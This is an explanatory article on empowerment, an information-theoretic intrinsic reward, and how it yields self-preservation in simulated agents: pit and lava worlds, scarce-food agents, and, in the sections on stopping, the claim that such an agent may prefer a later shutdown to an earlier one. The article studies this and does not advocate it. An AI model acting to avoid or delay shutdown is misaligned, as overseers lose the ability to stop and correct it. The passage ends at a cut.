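# Self-preservation and shutdown avoidance in agents that seek empowerment

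## What empowerment is, and why it is zero for an agent that can no longer act

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's actions can change what it later perceives. In this literature, an agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a bacterium, a robot, or a program that moves a figure around a simulated grid. An agent's empowerment in a given situation is the largest amount of information, in bits, that its next actions could carry to its later sensor readings. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire introduced the measure in 2005. Researchers have since used it as an intrinsic reward, a reward the agent computes from its own situation rather than from a task set by a designer.

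An agent that is dead, broken or switched off has no influence on anything it will perceive, so its empowerment is zero. An agent that picks actions leading to high empowerment will tend to avoid such states, even if nobody attached a penalty to them. This is self-preservation in the thin sense that the behaviour keeps the agent able to act, whether or not anything in the agent represents survival as a goal. The definition of empowerment needs some care because both this tendency and several of the ways it can fail follow from it.

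### The original motive

*Empowerment* by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, one of the two founding papers of 2005, starts from a problem about evolution. A single wrong action can kill an animal, and natural selection removes fatal habits only through the deaths of the animals that have them. Because populations are small compared with the number of possible behaviours, this feedback seemed too sparse to explain how well animals cope. The three conjectured that the same utility function, a rule for scoring situations, helps individuals of every species survive. It also had to be local, so that an animal could apply it without knowing the whole world or remembering a long past.

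More sugar gives a bacterium more options, as higher rank does for a chimpanzee and more money does for a person. Othello players had already found that their strategy improved sharply when they counted mobility, the number of moves open to a player. The other founding paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, summarizes the idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

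That paper mentions death only in a footnote about a predator living in the maze that the agent is exploring. According to the footnote, a natural way to include the predator is to assume that all actions have the same effect once it has eaten the agent, so empowerment drops to zero.

Three years later, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) gave survival a much more central role in *Keep Your Options Open*. They proposed that a measure like empowerment could guide organisms towards behaviour that helps them survive where evolution has not yet supplied a specific drive, and that it might eventually develop into ordinary drives such as hunger or the avoidance of pain. They thought it unlikely that animals compute the quantity directly. *Empowerment*, a review by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), uses stronger wording, equating vanishing empowerment with the agent's death and saying that maximising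 empowerment provides "a natural drive for death aversion". It acknowledges that the evidence for the biological hypothesis was not conclusive.

### The channel from actions to sensors

The formal model is a loop that runs in discrete time steps. At each step, the agent reads its sensor and takes an action. The action changes the state of the world, which determines the next sensor reading. Klyubin and his co-authors treat part of this loop as a communication channel. The agent's actuator is the sender, its sensor some steps later is the receiver, and the world carries the signal between them.

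Mutual information measures how much a received signal reveals, on average, about the signal sent. For actions $A$ and sensor readings $S$ it is

$$I(A;S)=\sum_{a,s}p(a)\,p(s\mid a)\,\log_2\frac{p(s\mid a)}{\sum_{a'}p(a')\,p(s\mid a')}$$

where $p(a)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ and $p(s\mid a)$ is the probability that reading $s$ follows. Picture a panel with two buttons, one of which turns a lamp red and the other green. An agent that presses each button half the time sends one bit per press to its own eyes. If a fault shows the wrong colour one time in ten, a press carries about 0.53 bits. If the colour is random, it carries nothing.

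Mutual information is also zero if the wiring is perfect and the agent always presses the same button, because the lamp then reveals nothing new. That would be a poor measure of control, since the agent could have pressed the other one. Channel capacity removes the dependence on habit by taking the maximum over all ways of choosing actions. Empowerment over $n$ steps, starting from state $r$ of the world, is this capacity for sequences of $n$ actions:

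$$\mathfrak{E}_n(r)=\max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;S_{t+n}\mid r)$$

The horizon $n$ is the number of steps ahead over which one computes empowerment. In the standard, open-loop version, the agent fixes the whole action sequence in advance and observes the result only at the end. Some later work, including *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), lets each action depend on what the agent has observed so far. This feedback can raise the capacity, but an agent that cannot affect anything still has zero empowerment, whatever it observes.

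In a deterministic world, empowerment is $\log_2$ of the number of distinct sensor readings that the agent can bring about. Mutual information is $H(S)-H(S\mid A)$, the uncertainty about the reading minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. When outcomes are deterministic, the second term is zero, so maximizing mutual information means maximizing $H(S)$, which is largest when every reachable reading is equally likely. On an open grid, an agent that senses its position and can move in four directions or stay put can reach $2n^2+2n+1$ cells in $n$ steps. For five steps, that is 61 cells, or 5.93 bits of empowerment.

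Empowerment measures only the effects an agent can sense. When Klyubin and colleagues put a pushable box on the grid, five-step empowerment near the box rose as high as 7.79 bits, because the agent could end in the same cell with the box in different places. This increase disappeared when they made the agent unable to perceive the box, although it could still push the box.

When outcomes are noisy, counting successor states no longer works, so researchers find the maximum numerically, usually with the iterative Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) interprets the result as the logarithm of the *effective* number of successor states that the agent can induce, so two actions whose outcomes overlap heavily count as fewer than two states.

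### Why death scores zero, and what else does

An absorbing state is a state that no action can leave, such as death in a simulation. The central fact about it takes two lines to prove:

1. In an absorbing state the world stays the same whatever the agent does, so every action sequence $a$ gives the same distribution of readings, $p(s\mid a)=q(s)$.
2. The denominator in the formula is then $\sum_{a'}p(a')\,q(s)=q(s)$, every fraction equals 1 and every logarithm equals 0, so $I(A;S)=0$ for every choice of $p(a)$, and the maximum is zero too.

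The claim that a dead agent has zero empowerment assumes that its sensor reports only on the world. Salge, Glackin and Polani point out in their 2013 review that an agent able to sense every action it has taken can tell all its action sequences apart, and so has the same high empowerment everywhere. A simulated agent whose memory kept logging its commands after death would therefore have positive empowerment, so death must also stop this logging for empowerment to be zero.

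An agent can have zero empowerment without being dead. Zero empowerment means that nothing the agent could do within the horizon would change its sensor reading at the end. An agent confined to a single cell has zero empowerment if it senses only its position. So does an agent in an environment so turbulent that every action throws it into a random cell. Klyubin and colleagues' 2008 paper gives an example that involves neither confinement nor noise. A pole is hinged to a cart, which the controller can push left or right with a force of 10 newtons. If the pole starts beyond a critical angle, no sequence of ten pushes can change where it ends up, so empowerment drops abruptly to zero while the pole is still in the air.

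Empowerment doesn't take into account what happens after the horizon, whether good or bad for the agent. With a horizon of 10 steps, an agent that is certain to die at step 20 may score as high as one that is perfectly safe, and an agent whose cage opens at step 11 scores the same as a dead one.

*Active Inference* (2026) separates objective empowerment, which uses the true dynamics of the world, from subjective empowerment, which uses the agent's beliefs about them. An agent can act only on subjective empowerment. If its model of some region is vague, the region looks noisy and scores low, and the agent may avoid it as it would a real hazard. The agent will also give a pit a positive score if its model shows a way out, however deep the pit really is.

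### A corridor with a pit

An invented corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, illustrates most of these points. A pit, numbered 0, is to the left of cell 1, and the agent can enter it but never leave. A wall is to the right of cell 5. The agent senses its position, can move left, stay or move right, and has a horizon of two steps. The last two columns of the table each cover a version of the corridor with one feature changed.

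| Cell | Possible positions after two actions | Empowerment in bits | If a wall replaces the pit | If the agent can slip at cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pit) | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1.58 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.32 | 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

Empowerment counts the pit as one reachable outcome, like any other cell, so cell 1, beside the pit, scores 2 bits, while cell 5, beside the wall, scores 1.58. Replacing the pit with a wall would make the corridor safer, but it would lower the empowerment of the two nearest cells, because the agent would no longer have the option of falling in.

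Suppose the agent always takes the action whose next state has the highest expected empowerment. From cell 1, moving left leads to a state with 0 bits, staying gives 2 bits and moving right gives 2.32, so the agent moves right. It never has a reason to go back from cells 2 and 3. The agent therefore keeps away from the pit, even though the possibility of falling in raises the empowerment of the cells at the edge.

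This difference is easy to miss because the definition of empowerment contains a distribution over actions that looks like a policy. From cell 1, the distribution that achieves the maximum makes all four outcomes equally likely, and one of them is the pit. An agent that behaved this way would die within two steps a quarter of the time. *Goal Revelation* warns against this reading, because the maximising distribution is used to score a state and does not describe how an agent will behave. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *potential* empowerment, which is the capacity and a property of the state, from *effective* empowerment, which is the information that a particular way of behaving actually transmits. In the corridor, an agent at cell 1 that maximised effective empowerment over the next two steps would sometimes jump into the pit.

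Now suppose the ground at the edge is loose, so that whatever the agent does from cell 1, it slips into the pit with probability 0.2. The score of cell 1 drops from 2 bits to 1.38, because ending up in the pit no longer shows whether the agent jumped or slipped, and the other outcomes have become unreliable. Cell 1 now ranks below the cell by the wall, as it does whenever the chance of slipping is above about 12 per cent. The other cells keep their scores, because from each of them the agent can still reach every outcome on its list for certain.

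The drop in empowerment would occur even if the pit were not deadly, because channel capacity depends only on how well the agent can tell its actions apart by their outcomes. The pit's deadliness matters later in the calculation, when the agent averages empowerment over possible next states and the pit contributes zero. At cell 1, staying put now has an expected empowerment of 0.8 × 1.38, or 1.10 bits, against 1.86 for moving right. Because unpredictability alone lowers empowerment, a safe but slippery floor may well score below a firm ledge over a drop, and an agent that follows the scores would then choose the ledge.

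With a horizon of five steps or more, the agent can reach all six positions from any live cell, so every live cell scores 2.58 bits. The agent then has no reason to prefer one live cell to another, but it still prefers all of them to the pit.

### Greedy choice and the long run

Most of the early work uses greedy empowerment maximisation. This rule is short-sighted because it compares only the states one step ahead, but each state's score covers a further $n$ steps. In Klyubin and colleagues' cart experiment, a controller using this rule with ten-step empowerment balanced the pole upright, with no instruction to do so and no overall plan. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, used the same rule with 15-step empowerment for an agent in a world of blocks. The agent avoided death without any penalty for dying.

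Empowerment is not a value function in the sense of reinforcement learning, where agents learn to maximise reward accumulated over time. Salge and colleagues stress in the 2013 review that always moving to the neighbouring state with the highest empowerment need not maximise any cumulative total. In a maze, a greedy agent walks to the nearest local peak and stays there, even if the next room is much better. Greedy control works better on a pendulum, but only because a moving pendulum cannot hold its position, so its momentum carries it through low-empowerment states to higher ones.

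Ji and colleagues train their agents to maximise the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathfrak{E}(s_t)$, the discounted sum of the empowerment of every state the agent passes through. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later states less weight. In the corridor, both this rule and the greedy one avoid the pit, but they compare different amounts. With $\gamma=0.9$, an agent that stays at cell 2 forever collects about 23 bits in total and would lose nearly all of them by falling. The greedy agent compares only the 2.32 bits of its next state with zero.

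The two rules can also disagree about survival. Suppose a ledge offers 3 bits of empowerment after accounting for noise, but kills the agent with probability 0.05 at every step it stays, while a safe path next to it offers 2.8 bits, with no penalty for moving there. The greedy agent compares 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 with 2.8 and stays on the ledge. It makes the same comparison at every step, and after 50 steps it has about an 8 per cent chance of still being alive. With $\gamma=0.99$, the summed score is roughly 50 bits on the ledge and 280 on the path, so an agent that maximises the sum leaves at once. Whether an empowerment-seeking agent avoids small repeated risks therefore depends on which of the two rules it follows.

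### Four ways for an agent to stop

Dying in a pit is a simple case. Artificial agents can stop acting in more varied ways, either permanently or temporarily, and these need separate names.

*Episode termination* is the end of a run in reinforcement learning, after which no further reward counts. It is a convention of training and does not by itself determine what the agent's model predicts will happen next. Often the next event is a *reset*, which returns the agent to a starting state. A reset is not an absorbing state and can even be attractive. In a simulated taxi task that Jung and colleagues analysed, delivering the passenger teleports the taxi back to the centre of the map, which raises empowerment near the destination.

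*Shutdown* means switching an agent off when the agent's model does not predict that it will be restored. It is formally the same as the pit, except that the cause is a person's decision rather than a fall. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) defines terminal states in the same way, as states from which the agent's own world model contains no continuation and from which no external reset brings recovery. Even if somebody outside might repair the machine, the state is absorbing in the agent's model, so the agent's subjective empowerment there is zero. An agent that wrongly expects a prompt restart will assign positive empowerment to being switched off permanently.

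*Interruption* is a temporary stop or override after which the agent acts again. Its effect on empowerment depends mostly on the horizon. If the corridor agent is held still at cell 3 for one step, it has one free action left within its two-step horizon, which gives it three possible outcomes and 1.58 bits of empowerment instead of 2.32. If it is held for two steps, its empowerment is zero, the same as in the pit, even if its model correctly predicts that it will be free on the third step.

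## A simulated agent surrounded by lava

In the 2014 experiments of Salge and colleagues, the hazard is lava, which can flow towards the agent. The pit in the corridor, by contrast, is fixed, and the agent can move away from it with a single step to the right. The agent in the lava experiments can dig, build and carry material. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether empowerment would lead an agent to rebuild its surroundings, and they added lava to see whether empowerment would also keep the agent alive.

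### The block world

The world is a three-dimensional grid inspired by the computer game Minecraft. Each cell is empty or contains earth, lava or the agent. On every turn the agent takes one of twelve actions. Four of them move it north, east, south or west. If a block is in the way, the agent climbs onto it, or stays where it is if the space above the block is full. Six more actions each target one neighbouring cell, either at one of the four sides, above or below. The agent can carry one block at a time. If it is carrying nothing, these actions pick up a block from the target cell, and if it is carrying a block, they put it there if the cell is free. The last two actions are doing nothing and destroying the carried block. An agent with nothing beneath it falls one cell per turn, but earth stays wherever the agent puts it, even in mid-air.

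Lava flows down into an empty cell below it. If it rests on earth, it spreads sideways into empty neighbouring cells. An agent dies if lava is in any of the six cells that share a face with its own. Diagonal neighbours don't count, so the agent can safely stand on the bank of a lava stream, or on top of a block that has lava on all sides. In the program, death means only that the agent's move commands stop having any effect.

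### Estimating empowerment by sampling

To choose an action, the agent simulates each of its twelve possible actions and estimates the empowerment of the state that would follow. Its model consists of the program's own rules and the position of every block, so its predictions are exact. Salge and colleagues set aside how an agent might learn such a model. The horizon is 15 steps, and the only sensor reading is the agent's position at the end. Because the world is deterministic, empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of cells the agent could end up in.

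There are $12^{15}$ possible sequences, or about 15 quadrillion, too many to check. But even the largest world with lava has only 168 cells, so many sequences must end in the same cell, and a sample can find many of the reachable cells. For each candidate action, the agent simulates 1,000 random 15-step sequences and counts the distinct cells where they end. It takes the action with the highest count and breaks ties at random.

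If a random sequence ends in cell $s$ with probability $p(s)$, then $m$ samples will find on average about

$$|S|-\sum_{s}(1-p(s))^m$$

of the $|S|$ reachable cells. With 1,000 samples, the agent has a 63 per cent chance of finding a cell that one sequence in a thousand reaches, but less than a 10 per cent chance if only one in ten thousand does. The estimate can therefore be too low but never too high, and it is worst for states whose options depend on a few exact sequences.

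Salge and colleagues saw two advantages in this error. The randomness can move an agent off a position that is better than its neighbours but worse than one further away. The agent also reacts more strongly to losing nearby cells, which it can usually reach by many routes, than to losing cells at the edge of its horizon. But a slow threat hardly affects the agent's choices until it is close.

### Staircases, bridges and rising lava

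The first experiment, which had no lava, compared three bodies in a 3×3×8 world: one that could climb a block, one that couldn't, and one that could fly. The climbing agent built staircases, while the flying agent cleared away blocks, which were only obstacles to it. The non-climbing agent usually stayed put because it could not have come back up after digging down. Its score still included the cells it could have reached by digging. Salge and colleagues mention a variant, sustainable empowerment, that counts only states from which the agent could return.

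All the later experiments used the climbing agent. In the second experiment, a stream of lava divided a 5×6×5 world in two, and the agent started in the smaller part. In nearly every run, it first built a bridge. It usually took a block one step back from the bank (taking one at the edge would have dropped the agent next to the lava), placed it over the stream and climbed across. The agent never touched the lava or let the lava flow into it. The greedy rule doesn't plan a bridge, but each step towards building one seems to have raised the 15-step count. After crossing, the agent's behaviour varied much more from run to run, possibly because staircases and holes offered smaller gains than the bridge had.

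The third experiment was the hardest test of survival. The world measured 8×3×7, with earth in the lower four levels. The agent started in one corner, and an uncontained block of lava lay above ground level in another, spreading every five turns. At first the agent moved towards the middle, wandered, dug and placed blocks. The estimates for its actions were all between about 55 and 65 cells, close enough for sampling error to change their order. From about turn 10 the estimates began to fall, as the lava cut short more and more of the sampled sequences. A 15-step horizon covers only three advances of the lava, so the agent could not have foreseen early on that the whole surface would flood.

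The agent's next actions depended on how its earlier digging and building had left the ground. The most common result was an island, which the agent made by placing a block at the level of the lava and standing on it. Sometimes it added small bridges to other blocks, and sometimes it just stayed there. Salge and colleagues plotted the estimates for one island run. In that run, the island was complete around turn 40, and the values then split into distinct groups. Actions that would soon have killed the agent, such as stepping off the island, had clearly lower values than the others. Such a rough estimator could work because sampling error decided between actions only when their values were similar, and the values had separated by the time a mistake would have been fatal.

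The second most common solution was a cave. The agent dug a hole, covered it with a block and tunnelled outwards. Just after it dropped into the hole, the estimates for all its actions were very low, but they recovered as it dug. It could eventually reach more cells than the agent on the island. Whenever it stood directly under the ceiling, the estimate for removing the block above it fell to zero, because lava would have poured in.

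In other runs the agent stopped the lava with a dam and a trench, using blocks it had placed earlier, mostly by accident. The trench works because lava that flows over a hole fills it and then spreads no further. In the plotted run this barrier was in place around turn 30. The estimates then levelled off, except for occasional low values for actions that would have breached the barrier.

No agent died in about 50 observed trials. This is good evidence that survival was not just luck in a few selected runs, though the true death rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent per trial. Salge and colleagues do not report how often an agent acting at random would have survived in the same world.

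### The comparison with a penalty for touching lava

A designer could instead give the agent a large penalty for touching lava. Salge and colleagues did not build such a reinforcement learning agent, but they consider it safe to assume that it would avoid lava too. In their view, empowerment also produced the agent's other behaviours, such as excavating a cave to regain mobility and building bridges to disconnected islands. A designer could reward each of these behaviours separately, but would have to specify them all. Salge and colleagues grant that a real animal would more likely avoid lava because it hurts than to preserve its future options. They argue for empowerment as a guide in situations too new for evolved reflexes or hand-written rules.

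The argument seems right but incomplete. An agent that cares only about a lava penalty has nothing more to gain once it is standing on a one-block island. Empowerment also discourages accidents that nobody thought to list, such as falling into a shaft too deep to climb out of. But a designer can make a penalty as large as necessary, whereas an empowerment-seeking agent that dies loses only the options it would otherwise have had. When those are few, it loses little by dying, and in some later simulations agents stopped avoiding death.

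In 2026, Ji and colleagues compared an agent trained on a learned estimate of empowerment with one trained on a plain survival reward of 1 for every step. Both played Crafter, a game resembling Minecraft in which the agent sees only part of a large world, gathers materials, makes tools and meets hostile zombies and skeletons. The survival-reward agent learned only survival skills. The empowerment agent also learned to dodge and kill enemies, but it crafted tools as well, and early in training it built shelters out of plants and crafting tables. The evidence for the empowerment agent's survival skills consists of selected episodes rather than death rates, so it supports the claim that empowerment produces more than survival but doesn't show that empowerment keeps an agent alive as well as a survival reward does.

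Ji and colleagues measured empowerment over the agent's inventory but not over its health, hunger or thirst, because an agent that seeks empowerment over its health would gain from a skill that lowers it.

### What the survival result depends on

The agent's avoidance of lava depends most on how the program codes death. If touching lava had left the agent's commands working, it would have had no reason to avoid it. Lava also disables the agent at once, without injuring it first. In Quanta Magazine's interview *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017), Salge described a game companion that looked two or three steps ahead and was supposed to protect a human player's empowerment as well as its own. It ignored the loss of the first eight or nine of the player's ten health points, and occasionally shot the player, because losing those points didn't change what the player could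 do in the next few steps. If the agent in the block world had died only at its tenth burn, it would likewise have had no reason to avoid the early ones, unless the tenth fell within the steps it looked ahead.

An agent that seeks empowerment can avoid a hazard even when the hazard doesn't kill it permanently. In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015), flowing lava reset the agent instead of killing it. The agent had a horizon of only five steps, yet it built a wall at the entrance to a maze corridor to keep the lava out, and in a second scenario it blocked a passage with bricks. A reset can still lower empowerment if it breaks the link between the agent's actions and where it ends up. In a related simulation with a predator, capture sent the agent to a random place unrelated to its earlier actions. The lava results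 are example runs without survival counts.

Mohamed and Rezende also did not give their agent a model. It learned to estimate empowerment from images and from its own interactions with the world, so a perfect model is not necessary for this kind of behaviour. But the resets may have made this learning possible, because an agent that dies for good when it touches lava can't learn from the contact. A wrong model can also make an agent too cautious. Salge told Quanta Magazine that the companion at first assumed the player would act at random, so it kept to positions where the player couldn't kill it.

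Counting only the agent's location makes little difference once the agent is dead, but while it is alive, this choice affects how much danger lowers a score. As with the corridor's pit, a sampled sequence that ends in death at a new location still adds one to the count, so a dangerous state scores lower only because a dead agent cannot move in the remaining steps. An action that kills the agent at once reduces the count to one cell, while one that leads to death at step 14 barely lowers the score.

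How the agent samples possible futures also matters. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) compared the random estimator with tree search in a nearly identical lava world. Tree search runs more of its simulations from first moves that have already led to new positions. In one test, the agent stood on a small platform surrounded by lava, with a ready-made narrow bridge to a much larger area. With a ten-step horizon and at most 10,000 simulated steps per decision, the random estimator started towards the bridge in 2 per cent of runs, and the best version of tree search did so in 52 per cent. That version also counted the positions visited along the way, so it could distinguish between two sequences that ended in the same death. An agent that misses this bridge survives with fewer options, but one whose only escape from rising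 lava was equally narrow could easily miss that too. The 2014 agents searched far more thoroughly, with about 180,000 simulated steps per decision.

Both studies used a deterministic block world, which the estimator requires because it only counts end positions. If the lava had moved a dead agent at random, the estimator would have counted many cells as reachable. The full definition of empowerment does not have this flaw, but Salge and colleagues found that it required too much computation over 15 steps in a noisy block world.

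Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, tested a smaller flat grid with fatal lava and slippery ice, where the agent could not control where it ended up. Their simplest agent learned the effects of its actions by counting and maximised one-step empowerment accumulated over time. It never died in 10,000 steps, but only because it stayed where it started. An agent that instead sought information explored the most, but often slipped off the ice into the lava and died. Adding the two rewards together gave a better ratio of discoveries to deaths.

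The set-up helps to explain why the empowerment-seeking agent stayed put. Its three actions were to move forward, turn left and turn right. On firm ground these always lead to three different states, even in front of a wall, so every known position scores the same 1.58 bits. Its model initially treats all actions as having the same effects in places it has not tried, so those places score zero. A second version, which learned its model from images, explored the whole starting room but never got past the walls and lava at the exit. Standing still was safe because Mantiuk and colleagues' lava did not move, whereas standing still on the open surface of the 2014 world would have been fatal.

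## Three simulated agents sharing too little food

*Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Survival and Control* (Guckelsberger and Polani, 2014) studies agents that die if they stop eating and share a food supply that may run out. Each agent follows the greedy rule and seeks only empowerment. The lava agents, by contrast, had no rivals and never had to eat, so each could stand on its island indefinitely once it was finished.

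### The rules

Each agent is satisfied, in need or dead, and in each round it can either eat or idle. Eating takes 2 units from the store and leaves the agent satisfied. An agent that idles, or that tries to eat when the store holds fewer than 2 units, drops one level, from satisfied to in need or from in need to dead. It must therefore eat at least every second round to stay alive. All three agents start in need, so each must eat in the first round to survive.

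The agents take turns in a fixed order, and a round is one turn for each. The store holds at most 12 units of food and grows by 0, 1 or 2 units every turn, depending on the setting. Each agent senses its own condition and the level of the store. It can't see the other two agents and only notices them through the food that disappears.

Guckelsberger and Polani measure scarcity by comparing the food available over a whole run with what the agents would eat if all of them ate at every turn. A run lasts eight rounds, or 24 turns, so three constant eaters would need 48 units:

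$$S=1-\frac{r_0+24\,g}{48}$$

Here $r_0$ is the amount in the store at the start and $g$ is its growth per turn. Scarcity is 0 if everyone can eat all the time and 1 if there is no food. If the store starts full, scarcity is 0.25 when it grows by 1 unit per turn and 0.75 when it never grows.

### Guessing what the others will eat

To predict how much food the store will hold at its next turn, an agent first works out the effect of its own action as if it were alone. It then corrects for growth and for what its peers will have eaten. It assumes either that its peers are *greedy* and eat at every turn, or that they are *parsimonious* and eat only as often as they must, which it models as a 50 per cent chance of a meal at each turn.

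Under the greedy assumption, the agent treats one future as certain, while under the parsimonious one it spreads probability over many possible futures. After each round, the agent compares its prediction with what it finds and shifts the probabilities by 0.1. Guckelsberger and Polani kept this learning slow so that the initial assumption would keep affecting the agent's behaviour.

This study measures the horizon in rounds. For empowerment, an outcome is the agent's condition together with the level of the store at the end of the horizon. If the agent assumes greedy peers, its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes it can reach.

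### Risk-seeking, risk-averse and mixed strategies

With zero scarcity, the store gains 6 units per round, exactly what three agents consume if they all eat every round. An agent that assumes its peers are greedy can hold the level steady by eating or let it rise by idling, but it cannot lower it. It can therefore reach more levels from a low store than from a high one. With a horizon of at least two rounds, the agent keeps eating. Guckelsberger and Polani call this strategy risk-seeking because an agent that prefers a low store and underestimates its peers' appetite may not have enough left for its next meal.

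With a scarcity of 0.25, the store gains only 3 units per round and two greedy peers take 4, so it shrinks even if the agent idles. A high store then leaves the most outcomes open, so the agent favours actions that preserve it. This risk-averse strategy makes mistakes about the peers less dangerous.

At the same scarcity of 0.25, the agent uses the mixed strategy when it assumes its peers are parsimonious. Empowerment is then highest when the store is at an intermediate level. A satisfied agent eats while there is plenty and starts saving once the store falls below a threshold. A longer horizon raises that threshold, so the agent starts saving earlier. At a scarcity of 0.75, an agent with a horizon of more than three rounds saves from the beginning.

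The action rule is the same in all these cases. An agent becomes thrifty or wasteful because of what it predicts about the food and its peers.

### Survival over eight rounds

Guckelsberger and Polani ran 21,600 simulations, covering 27 levels of scarcity, eight horizons and both assumptions about peers. They repeated each combination 50 times because agents sometimes had no preference between their two actions.

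The assumption about peers made little difference to how many agents were alive after eight rounds. Survival dropped suddenly at a scarcity of 0.47 (0.46 by the formula), where the store starts with 2 units and grows by 1 at each turn. The three agents' first meals require 6 units in total, but the starting store and a full round of growth supply only 5, so at least one agent must die. With one more unit at the start, all three could survive by eating every second round, because the store would regrow the 6 units they need every two rounds.

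The assumption mattered more halfway through, after four rounds, when many more agents were alive at scarcities above 0.47 if they had assumed parsimonious peers. At 0.75 all three were alive, even with a horizon of one round. They did better than at 0.47 because the store started full and so held plenty of food at first, although it never grew. At 0.47 the store did grow, but it started nearly empty, so an agent died in the first round.

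This half-time advantage may be smaller than it looks. At a scarcity of 0.75, three agents that eat every round empty the store of 12 units in round 2 and die in round 4. If they eat every second round, the food lasts until round 3 and they die in round 5. After round 4, all the agents are dead in the first case and alive in the second, but they live only one round longer in the second. No strategy could have kept all three alive for the full eight rounds, because each agent needs 8 units to survive that long and 12 units are too few even for two.

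### Indifference to death

When food is scarce and agents assume their peers are greedy, some let themselves die even though they could have eaten. Guckelsberger and Polani call this "suicidal behaviour". At a scarcity of 0.75, it happens even with a horizon of one round if the store holds fewer than 7 units.

When an agent is in need and the store holds 6 units, it expects that if it eats, its peers will take the remaining 4. It will then be satisfied, but the store will be empty, so eating and idling will both put it back in need. That state has zero empowerment because the agent's choice makes no difference. If the agent idles now, it dies, and death also has zero empowerment. The greedy rule therefore scores the two actions equally and the agent picks one at random, even though eating would keep it alive for this round and the next.

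A longer horizon can make this worse. Guckelsberger and Polani's table gives the highest empowerment, in bits, that an agent can have in any state at the start of a run:

| Scarcity | Greedy peers assumed, horizon of 4 rounds | Greedy peers assumed, horizon of 6 rounds | Parsimonious peers assumed, horizon of 4 rounds | Parsimonious peers assumed, horizon of 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.46 | 1.95 | 1.73 |
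| 0.25 | 3.32 | 3 | 2.14 | 2.1 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1.81 | 0.64 |

At a scarcity of 0.75 and assuming greedy peers, a satisfied agent with a full store has 1 bit of empowerment over a horizon of four rounds, because it can end up either dead or alive but in need. Over six rounds its empowerment is 0, because it will be dead and the store empty whatever it does. No state has higher empowerment at that horizon, so every living state scores the same as death. The run starts with 12 units in the store and all three agents in need. An agent with a six-round horizon may therefore starve on its first turn although the store is full, while an agent with a one-round horizon would eat.

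The parsimonious assumption avoids the tie because it leaves some chance that the peers won't take everything. The agent may still be alive in six rounds if it eats now, but it certainly won't be if it idles. Its actions therefore affect whether it survives, so its empowerment stays above zero. Uncertainty usually lowers empowerment, as it does in the upper rows of the table, but here it preserves the agent's preference for living.

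Guckelsberger and Polani describe the doomed agents as "helpless over the long term" and attribute this to an overly pessimistic view of the future. The pessimism is partly an error, since the peers may eat less than expected or die, and the survivors' empowerment can recover as they correct their predictions. But an accurate prediction of death would produce the same indifference, because empowerment, as this study defines it, depends only on where the agent can be at the end of the horizon. Surviving extra rounds before then does not increase it, so a doomed agent has no reason to eat, unlike an agent rewarded for each round it survives.

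Guckelsberger and Polani suggest matching the horizon to the time an agent can expect to survive. They don't report how many agents died through indifference, so the size of the effect on survival is unclear. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* argues that agents with higher empowerment should be better able to avoid death, but acknowledges that the horizon strongly affects behaviour. The scarce-food agents show that this relationship can fail depending on the choice of horizon.

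Defining the outcome differently would remove part of the problem. Ji and colleagues measure the agent's influence on its state at a randomly drawn later time, with nearer times more likely. Under that definition, a satisfied agent with 6 units in the store would have positive empowerment even if it were certain to be dead in six rounds, because it could still decide whether to eat now or next time, which would change its condition in between. It would not help the agent in need with 6 units, which really has no choices left after its meal.

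The same reasoning applies if the unavoidable end is a shutdown instead of starvation. If an agent were certain to be off at the end of its horizon, and its final sensor reading would be the same whatever it did, it would have no reason under this rule to prefer a later shutdown to an earlier one. If any action gave it even a small chance of still being on at that point, it would again prefer the later shutdown.

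### Where the assumption about peers comes from

Guckelsberger and Polani supplied both assumptions about peers as fixed guesses. Salge and colleagues had pointed out in their 2013 review that when several agents each maximise their own empowerment, the result depends heavily on the scenario. In some scenarios one agent can gain only at another's expense, and in others they all do well.

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) calculate the agents' empowerment jointly. Each agent treats the effects of the others' actions as noise on its own channel. The calculation adjusts one agent's distribution over actions at a time until no agent could raise its own empowerment by changing only its own distribution. With two mechanically linked pendulums, this method produced dominance when one was stronger and cooperation when they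 were about equally strong.

This method makes the agents' expectations about one another mutually consistent, but it might not prevent indifference to death. If the consistent prediction is that everyone starves, every state still scores zero. Shah and colleagues tested the method on the pendulums and a simulated flock, which involve neither food nor death. When choosing an action, each of their agents also assumes that the others do nothing at that moment, which would be a serious mistake at a shared food store.

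### When the horizon is too short

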